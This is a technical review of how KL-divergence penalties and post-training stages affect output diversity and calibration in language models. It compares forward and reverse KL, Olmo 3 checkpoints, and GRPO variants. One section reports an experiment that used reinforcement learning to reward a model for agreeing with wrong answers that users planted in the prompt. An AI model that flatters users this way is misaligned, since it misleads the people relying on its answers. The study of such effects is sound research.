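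A second comparison in the same experiment makes that gap less convincing. Yao and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the penalty, a standard way to reduce noise that should leave the average update roughly unchanged. Their baseline was a crude one based on the average KL and the remaining length of the response. With it, reverse KL's average fell to 47.9%, a loss as large as the original gap between the directions, and forward KL's fell to 46.4%. Since changing the noise reduction can shift scores this much, results from one small model can't show which direction is better.

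The evidence closest to ordinary preference training comes from *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers, which a larger Qwen model scored from 1 to 10. Their training objective has two KL penalties, one for drifting from the original model and one for moving too far from the current policy in a single update. When they changed the second penalty from reverse to forward KL, learning was steadier but final reward was lower across three random seeds. They conclude that forward KL restricts exploration too much.

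The result is weak evidence about using forward KL to penalize drift from the reference model, because that penalty stayed reverse KL throughout. The forward KL term also entered the reward as w log w, with the current policy in place of the reference model. If the trainer treated this term as a fixed number, as PPO normally does, the term discouraged the responses it should have protected, as described earlier.

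DAR, the main method of He and colleagues, has two reverse KL penalties but successfully fits the policy to the resulting target by minimising forward KL. This step becomes supervised fine-tuning on the policy's samples, with more weight on high-reward ones. Averaged over summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, a GPT-4 judge preferred DAR's answers to the starting model's 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. When the researchers optimised the same objective with a standard policy gradient instead, the reward collapsed during training. None of these comparisons measured diversity.

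### When a stronger penalty is not enough

If reverse KL lets a model drop old solutions, one remedy is to increase β. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARMOR* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first trained the model without a penalty until its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was about to decline. They then continued training from that best checkpoint, which they also used as the reference model.

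With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell after a brief improvement. With β at 1, it neither fell nor improved. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with β at 0.001. After 100 more steps, a larger β had cut reverse KL drastically, while forward KL had fallen much more slowly. The policy was therefore producing text that was likely under the reference model, but it still rarely produced some of the text the reference model would generate.

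The decline and stagnation more likely came from training only on the policy's own samples, which seldom contain the neglected solutions, than from the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, which Huang and colleagues blame. The same pattern appeared in their runs with k2, which follows the reverse KL gradient, and in their main runs, which put k3 in the loss. On fresh samples, k3 follows the forward KL gradient token by token. The match is only approximate here because each batch served 16 updates, so most updates used slightly old samples.

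Results with their remedy, ARMOR, support this explanation. ARMOR adds one correct answer from the reference model to each group of training answers, and this alone stopped the decline. A second change, which computes the training ratios for a mixture of the policy and the reference model, raised accuracy further but did not prevent collapse on its own. Together they increased accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.1% at the best checkpoint to 43.0%, and average pass@16 on three benchmarks from 60.5% to 62.3%. With another training algorithm, pass@16 stayed at 56.8%. ARMOR has no divergence penalty, so a method can retain old solutions by sampling from the reference model, without explicitly minimising forward KL.

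### The practical case for reverse KL

Reverse KL acts directly against over-optimisation, because the text that a reward model overrates is often text that the reference model would rarely produce. He et al. removed the pull towards the original model and kept only the pull towards the current policy. The answers became needlessly long, and 8% never ended properly. Forward KL would be a weaker safeguard, because there is a limit to how strongly it resists making a rare response more common.

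Reverse KL also takes little compute to estimate because it needs no extra samples, whereas ARMOR's additional answers from the reference model increase the compute used for generation by about 25%. But forward KL doesn't always take more compute. DPH-RL collects its answers once, before training, and then no longer needs the reference model.

The argument that reverse KL reduces forgetting is harder to assess. It rests on the earlier point that reinforcement learning can preserve old knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL to new data. Reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already gives, so the model can often improve with smaller changes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, the reverse KL model lost more mathematical knowledge than the model with no penalty, and the forward KL model preserved that knowledge best.

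These findings are compatible because whether forward KL causes or prevents forgetting depends on whose answers the model trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, forward KL pulls the model towards answers that somebody else wrote, while in DPH-RL it pulls the model back towards its own earlier answers. Reinforcement learning without any penalty still has the benefit of training on the model's own samples, so that benefit is separate from the benefit of a reverse KL penalty.

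### From checked answers to human preferences

The experiments with DPH-RL, FRPO and ARMOR all use verifiable rewards and report pass@k, which measures diversity only indirectly. A model that solves every problem with the same method each time scores 100%, while one that can solve half of the problems in five ways but none of the rest scores 50%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run 16 attempts and keep one that passes the tests, but someone who asks for a wedding speech usually reads one answer, and no program can pick the best of 16.

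The reward also has a different shape. When a program checks the answers, the target distribution keeps the correct solutions in their original proportions, so any narrowing among them happens during training, and rehearsal can counteract it. With a reward model trained on human comparisons and a small β, part of the narrowing is in the target distribution, so better sampling under the same penalty would not remove that part.

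Rehearsal also requires knowing which old answers are worth keeping. Li and colleagues rehearse only correct ones, and Huang and colleagues found that adding incorrect answers made training less stable. For a contested political question, selecting answers by a reward model's score instead of correctness would favour the majority's view before training starts. Rehearsing every answer would keep the minority's view, but also the reference model's mistakes.

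The helpfulness experiment by He and colleagues does not rely on checkable answers. Their AI judge agreed with human preferences on 73% of helpfulness comparisons, so its rewards are a reasonable, if imperfect, stand-in for human ones. But although this experiment is the closest to human preferences, it compared the two KL directions only on reward and did not measure variety. The clearest gains in variety come from experiments on SQL and mathematics.

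## How much diversity is lost for reasons other than the divergence?

Experiments that compare divergences usually start from a supervised fine-tuned model, so they can't show how much diversity was lost during that fine-tuning. In the open Olmo 3 models, most of the diversity disappeared at that stage. Reward maximisation, the network's limits and raters' preference for familiar text can narrow the output further, whichever divergence the penalty uses.

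### Where the Olmo 3 models lose diversity

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to fiction. The checkpoints form three lineages that share a base model:

- Think went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million answers from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
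- Instruct started from the Think model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. It then trained on about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three versions of GPT, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Only the DPO stages involve a reverse KL penalty. The table shows how each stage changed the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

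| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the diversity loss in Think. In Instruct, DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points lost, or about a third.

The largest loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which has a mass-covering objective because it minimises forward KL to its training data. A model that covers its training data faithfully will be only as diverse as that data, and two related teachers tend to write similar answers. Broader data can make a model more diverse again. Instruct began with 38% of the base model's diversity, and its own supervised fine-tuning raised that to 62%.

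DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity that Think still had, but more than a third of what Instruct had, so its small effect on Think doesn't show that DPO is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think was already so narrow that DPO had little left to remove.

Tülu 3 70B shows a similar pattern. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that the diversity of its poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning caused 71% of that loss, although DPO roughly halved what remained. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The training data may explain the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can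 leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

The loss was especially large on PRISM, whose prompts include contested questions about values. Diversity fell by 78% in both Think and Instruct, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for 97% of the fall in Think and 84% in Instruct. Embedding distance can't be used to identify which opinions disappeared. In a separate test, Think's answers still tended to contradict one another, whereas Instruct's did not, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think was expressing different opinions or just incoherent.

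The 93% that RL-Zero retained is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning without a penalty is safe for diversity. These models learned much less, which by itself preserves variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning before an answer reduces diversity. They made the Think models answer directly and concluded that diversity did not recover. That holds for PRISM, where embedding distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. But their summarisation results contradict it, since the distance roughly doubled on all three datasets, reaching 0.323 on one of them, compared with 0.353 for the base model. The summaries of news articles also became much worse.

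### Wrong answers and right answers

Some loss of diversity is desirable. Suppose a base model answers a problem 16 times and gives eight different wrong answers. A tuned model that is always right will give less varied answers, even if it uses as many valid methods as the base model.

Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer errors or because its correct answers become more alike. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct answers. If diversity falls by 0.10 overall and by 0.06 among correct answers, they treat 60% of the loss as correct answers becoming more alike and the rest as the removal of errors.

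| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The HumanEval figure may understate the loss of diversity, because text embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. When the researchers compared program structure instead, Think's correct solutions were very similar.

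Losing diversity among correct answers also reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model answering without written reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

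This method needs answers that a program can check, so it can't divide up the loss on PRISM or in fiction. Base models often wander off the subject, which must account for some of the 78% fall on PRISM. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct answers to the base model's answers on PRISM more than 80% of the time.

### What the lineages cannot show

The Olmo 3 study compares models that others had already trained. Think and Instruct differ in number of teachers, task mix, preference pairs and starting point, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters. Karouzos and colleagues say only that where diversity is lost "co-varies" with the data. A controlled test would be to train the same base model on the same prompts, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from ten.

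No one varied the divergence either. Karouzos and colleagues note that both lineages end up with similar diversity despite their different data, and infer that raising it will require a different algorithm, such as one with forward KL or no KL penalty. They didn't test forward KL, and the evidence for removing the penalty is mixed. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty slightly increased diversity in Think but reduced it in Instruct. On GSM8K, DPO had increased Instruct's diversity, but reinforcement learning then reduced it by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

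### Common answers get larger updates

Reinforcement learning can favour one of two equally good answers merely because the model already gives it more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, derives this for a simplified model in which each outcome i has its own adjustable score. Following the exact gradient of the average reward changes the odds between two outcomes at the rate

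d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Here p_i is the current probability of outcome i, and a_i is its reward minus the current average reward. The factor p_i appears because the model learns from its own samples, in which more probable outcomes appear more often.

In the earlier mathematics problem, the reference model finds the algebraic solution 30% of the time and the geometric solution 1% of the time. Both solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, so both solutions start with an advantage of 0.69, but the algebraic solution's score rises 30 times as fast. If we treat all wrong answers as one outcome, the odds of the algebraic solution over the geometric one grow from 30:1 to about 430:1 by the time wrong answers fall to 1%. The geometric solution then appears 0.23% of the time, whereas the target distribution under a small KL penalty would raise it to about 3%.

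In this example, the growth in the odds slows sharply as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of both correct solutions approaches zero. Each further hundredfold cut in errors makes the odds only about ten times more lopsided. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards 30 to 1, though weakly when β is small. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, describe the growth as exponential and the collapse as inevitable.

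Random sampling can reduce a model's diversity even after the model stops making errors. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple policy-gradient method that rewards every correct answer with 1. Once the model is always right, each update still makes the sampled answer slightly more likely. These changes cancel on average, but their random effects accumulate, much as a gene variant can take over a small population by chance. The researchers prove that the expected distance from an even spread over correct answers never falls.

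They also trained a small transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% training accuracy but ended up giving only one route for each pair of points. With a penalty, it was somewhat less accurate but kept many routes, and a stronger penalty preserved more of them. Removing the penalty made the narrowing worse, which is direct evidence against the penalty being its cause.

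### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling as a remedy, which divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. In practice, they estimate the probability from the group of answers that GRPO samples for each prompt. If 12 of 16 answers use algebra and 4 use geometry, each algebraic answer receives 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each geometric one receives 1/0.25 = 4. The rewards for each method total 16, so training no longer reinforces the common method more strongly.

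Without a KL penalty, training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the two solutions would each appear half the time. This increases variety beyond the reference model's, because it replaces the original 30 to 1 odds with even odds.

The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows what share of those answers the trained models found. Both methods used a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

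| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large gains came without changing the divergence. In a search for drug-like molecules, the method also found 1,580 distinct molecules above a high reward threshold, compared with 418 for the standard method.

On causal graphs, coverage ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the lower limit on estimated probabilities. The method also needs a way to recognise when two answers are the same. Sixteen essays will normally have 16 different wordings, so each would have an estimated probability of 1/16 and the scaling would have no effect. One could group essays by theme or by the opinion they express, but the choice of groups would determine which kind of variety the method protects.

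Rewards from human comparisons raise another problem because, under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of them changes their proportions but not the preferences they imply. Rewards of 1 and 3 would give a 25/75 split, while rewards of 11 and 13 would give 46/54.

### When the network cannot reach the target

If a network can't represent its target distribution, a small β can push it towards a few answers that it can produce reliably. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is correct if the first digit equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the reference model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. As β approaches zero, the target keeps all nine in the same proportions as the reference model.

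The policy chooses the third digit based only on the second, so it has no access to the first. One way for it to be right every time is to repeat the same digit. At β = 0.2, training gave 000 in 63% of cases, 111 in 20% and 222 in 14%. At β = 0.05, it gave 000 in 99.3%.

The network's limits explain why the policy dropped some correct sequences, but not why it kept only one. The same network could produce 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions. That policy would always be correct and would stay closer to the reference model than one that produces only 000, but gradient training did not find it. Dymetman saw similar collapse with a network that could represent the full target, and substantially reduced it by starting from a model trained at a larger β.

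Dymetman argues that fitting the model directly to the reference model's correct answers with forward KL could avoid the collapse. In the example, the best such fit keeps much more variety but is right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model.

Real language models are far more flexible than this one, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The mechanism is also the clearest case for the mode-seeking account. But as in the rehearsal experiments, the remedy needs correct answers sampled from the reference model as well as a different penalty.

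### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward itself may favour conventional answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and link it to psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process. They model it as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α measures how strongly raters favour text that a base model finds likely. This α has nothing to do with the α-divergences.

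To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 when they measured predictability with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with another base model. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, although AI systems supplied some or all of the labels in two of them.

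Putting this reward into the reverse KL target gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent on the reference model is 6.7. If the reference model tells two equally useful jokes 60% and 40% of the time, the tuned model would tell them 94% and 6% of the time, even if no rater considers the second joke less useful.

That calculation greatly overstates the effect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 20-token joke, α has to be divided by 20, which lowers the exponent to about 1.3 and gives a split of 63/37. For a 200-token answer, the exponent is only 1.03. A forward KL penalty would also give 63/37 for the joke, since the two divergences behave almost identically when reward gaps are this small. Typicality bias is probably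 real, but these estimates don't show that it causes most of the collapse.

Raters may also have good reasons to prefer predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Matching answers on correctness doesn't rule out differences in clarity or coherence, so α may partly measure quality. Replacing human raters with AI judges is unlikely to remove the bias, because AI judges also tend to favour text they find predictable. According to the same paper, post-training hardly changes this preference, even though it makes a model's own writing more predictable.

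Zhang and colleagues recovered some variety without retraining by asking a model for five answers with their probabilities. In Tülu 3 after DPO, this raised the diversity of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's level. The trained model can therefore still produce much of the variety that repeated sampling misses.

### How much could a new divergence recover?

DPO's penalty pulls the policy towards the supervised fine-tuned model, so even a perfect penalty could not restore diversity that supervised fine-tuning had already removed. The diversity lost during DPO is therefore a rough upper limit on what changing DPO's divergence could recover.

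| Models and task | DPO's share of the total loss |
|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | 6% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 35% |
| Think, PRISM | 3% |
| Instruct, PRISM | 14% |
| Tülu 3 70B, poems (up to DPO) | 29% |

The real gain from changing the divergence would probably be well below these figures. Some of the diversity lost during DPO comes from removing bad answers, and some comes from preferences that the model would learn under any divergence. In the f-DPO experiments, models trained with the divergences that added the most variety also learned the preferences least well. If a new divergence recovered half of the diversity that DPO removed, it would restore about 17% of the diversity lost in Instruct and 3% of that lost in Think.

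A better penalty can help more when a model with varied outputs loses that diversity during reinforcement learning, as Instruct did on GSM8K. That stage had no penalty, so developers could first try adding one, and then compare divergences. For the much larger loss on PRISM, they would do better to start with the answers they use for supervised fine-tuning.

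## What does preference training do to calibration?

Base models tend to be well calibrated when they answer a question directly, and post-training usually makes them overconfident. Calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report were an early sign of this, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite them as evidence that RLHF can harm calibration even while accuracy improves. Later studies of open models mostly found the same effect, but they also found that supervised fine-tuning contributes, that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm matters, and that token probabilities and stated confidence can move in opposite directions. These studies do not compare divergence penalties.

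### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Training on web text minimises log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets its best average score by giving each outcome its true probability. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of yes-or-no questions apart, and the answer is yes for 70% of them. The table shows how it would score if it gave "yes" different probabilities.

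| Probability of "yes" | Average log loss | Accuracy of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.61 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 66% |
| 99% | 1.39 | 69.6% |
| 100% | infinite | 70% |

Log loss is lowest at 70%, where the model is calibrated.

Calibration is harder for free-text answers than for one-token answers, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and nothing in next-token training refers to meanings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are usually calibrated about meanings too. They draw 50 responses to a question, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all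 questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. This confidence still comes from token probabilities, added up over different wordings.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from how much a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by adjusting its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Scaling down the probabilities of all wordings of its most likely answer until they total 60%, and scaling up everything else, would lower the log loss by about 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

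The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up at "Paris". It needs this estimate because making "Paris" answers less likely overall requires changing the probability of its first token. The theory therefore predicts calibration when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can test whether it can do this without knowing the correct answers, by training a small add-on to output that distribution directly.

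Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only the equivalence between calibration and loss. For the other steps, they offer proofs of weaker statements and experimental evidence. The theory applies only to questions resembling the training data, so it does not predict calibration on tests such as TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions.

### Three predictions and how they fared

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but that written reasoning or training on anything other than log loss can break this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two mathematics and two factual datasets, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

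Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their calibration did not improve with size or accuracy. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In the most direct comparison, among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained with DPO was much worse.

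Base models that reasoned in writing before answering school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but often many of their solutions reached other answers. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the same answer and the other 20 scatter, the model's confidence is 60%, although the answer is nearly certain to be correct. Narrowing the output would improve calibration here, so reducing diversity does not always worsen calibration.

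The add-on test supported the proposed condition: across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three answer styles, the models that could easily learn to predict their own answers were also better calibrated. Most of the failures involved written reasoning, where a model often cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem.

### Why expected reward favours certainty

The last column of the earlier table is the average reward if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. It rises with the probability of "yes" and is highest when the model says "yes" every time. This is because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so moving probability to the answer with the higher average reward always increases it. "Yes" is the right answer for someone who wants one best guess, but the model's probabilities no longer reflect the 30% chance that it is wrong.

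A KL penalty weakens this pull but doesn't make the objective proper. If the reference model outputs "yes" 70% of the time, the reverse KL target produces it 99.2% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it does so 78% of the time, which is still too high.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, apply the earlier argument about unpenalised rewards to verifiable rewards. A policy that maximises such a reward answers every training problem correctly, so its certainty about those problems is justified. It is overconfident on new problems, where it is just as certain but less often right.

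Training can also raise the probability of wrong answers to the training problems themselves. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) describes a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in which a substantial fraction of the wrong answers became much more likely than under the reference model. According to the paper, a KL penalty cannot target these increases alone, because it also resists useful increases in the probability of correct answers. The reward does not explain these increases either, because under every f-divergence penalty the target distribution never raises the probability of a response with the lowest possible reward. They must therefore come from how training generalises from one response to another.

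### Overconfidence after the whole pipeline

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It uses the probabilities the models assign to the answer letters A to D. It tests the tuned models with both a plain prompt and a prompt laid out as a conversation, to separate the effect of training from that of the chat format. The table shows the ECE in each case.

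| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, ECE rose from 0.06 before preference training to 0.19 afterward with the plain prompt and 0.22 with the chat format, while accuracy rose from 68% to 72% and 73%. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the training, and only a little from the format. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model.

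Damage to calibration varies widely between models. In the plain-prompt test, Llama 3.1 70B was better calibrated after tuning than Gemma 3 27B was before tuning. Each developer used its own data and several stages of training, so these figures cannot show how much of the harm came from preference training.

### Which stage does the damage?

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to versions of Tülu 3 8B from successive training stages. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

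| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The paper emphasises that the number of confident errors grew almost 14-fold. Much of that growth came from the final model giving about four times as many confident answers, most of which were correct. The error rate among confident answers roughly tripled, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO each adding about four percentage points.

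Even a 13% error rate may be less alarming than it looks, because these answers were about three tokens long. A three-token answer with an average probability of 0.95 per token has a probability of only 0.86 as a whole, so a well-calibrated model would get about 14% of answers at that threshold wrong, though many of the answers will have been above it.

Some of the paper's basic results also contradict each other. Instruction tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42% in one place, but raises it in another on both datasets that make up the test. The stage-by-stage pattern is plausible but needs confirmation from a more reliable study.

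Huang and colleagues also ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes through the data. ECE rose from 0.28 after the first pass to 0.41 after the last, and accuracy fell from 48% to 43%. This fits the earlier point that the DPO loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so longer training keeps pushing the probabilities apart.

The harm from supervised fine-tuning is consistent with the theory, even though this stage also minimises log loss, because log loss favours accurate probabilities only for the examples in the training set. If those examples differ from the questions people later ask, the model can be calibrated on the examples but overconfident on the questions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also finds that supervised fine-tuning alone can significantly degrade calibration, and suggests that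 it makes the model's internal representations of different prompts too similar. The Mistral-7B version in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison showed little of this harm, so the result probably depends on the data.

### Training on verifiable rewards

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured both kinds of confidence before and after. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows the effect of further reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

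| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Verbalised, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Verbalised, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Calibration improved on the standard measure, ECE, which fell by 0.06 for both kinds of confidence, mainly because accuracy rose by 11 points. Average confidence probably rose too, since the models were overconfident on most questions and ECE fell by less than accuracy rose.

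Ma and colleagues base their claim of growing overconfidence on a second measure, which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This measure rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. Their formula cannot give a value above the ECE, yet several of their values are higher. They may have averaged over only the overconfident groups. In that case, the increase would mean that the remaining overconfident answers became more overconfident, even though the total error shrank.

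The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret. After training, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so a user who trusted only high-confidence answers would have gained almost no accuracy.

Token probabilities are also more informative at some points in a response than at others. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same pool of mathematics problems by different methods. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token distribution was. Before any reasoning, the confidence of the copy trained with GRPO had an AUROC of 0.32 for predicting which problems it would solve, compared with 0.59 for the starting model. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the GRPO model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail.

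Once the solutions were complete, the GRPO model's confidence was the most useful. Taking a majority vote among only its most confident 10% of solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. For a model trained on a stronger model's solutions, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. These tests measure how well confidence ranks answers, not calibration. Halving every confidence score would leave the ranking unchanged but could make the ECE much worse.

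### Training a model to agree

Rewards that favour something other than the truth might do more harm. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by using GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was +1 for agreement and −1 for contradiction, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for language that sounded certain. Training ran for 750 steps with a KL penalty at β = 0.1.

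Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before the sycophantic training and 0.103 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). After a standard correction to the probabilities, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042, lower than the original model's 0.060.

Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, noting that the original model corrected the planted answer in two of three trial prompts. The design may also have missed the effect, because the reward depended on what the model wrote when a user had supplied a wrong answer, while the test measured the probabilities of answer letters on ordinary questions. A model could learn to flatter users in its written replies without changing those probabilities.

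### When the algorithm causes the overconfidence

Even a reward that is a proper score can produce overconfidence if the algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast events with uncertain outcomes. The model writes a probability for each event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

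The study compared four algorithms. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward from each reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The other two are ordinary GRPO and a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

In a simulation with 20 types of event, ordinary GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells, and the outcomes came from laboratory results.

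| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy was almost identical, so a benchmark that scored only whether each forecast was on the right side of 50% would not have detected the problem.

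An example shows how dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence. An event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model forecasts 80% half the time and 90% the other half. GRPO scores a group of forecasts against the same outcome. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts score 0.06 above the group average, and if it does not, they score 0.35 below. Their average advantage is 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.35 = −0.02, so without this division, training should make them less common. Dividing by the standard deviation turns +0.06 into +1 and −0.35 into −1. The average advantage becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training makes the overconfident forecasts more common.

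The division thus removes information about the size of each gain or loss and leaves mostly information about how often a forecast did better than the others. If an event has a chance above 50%, a higher forecast does better more often than a lower one.

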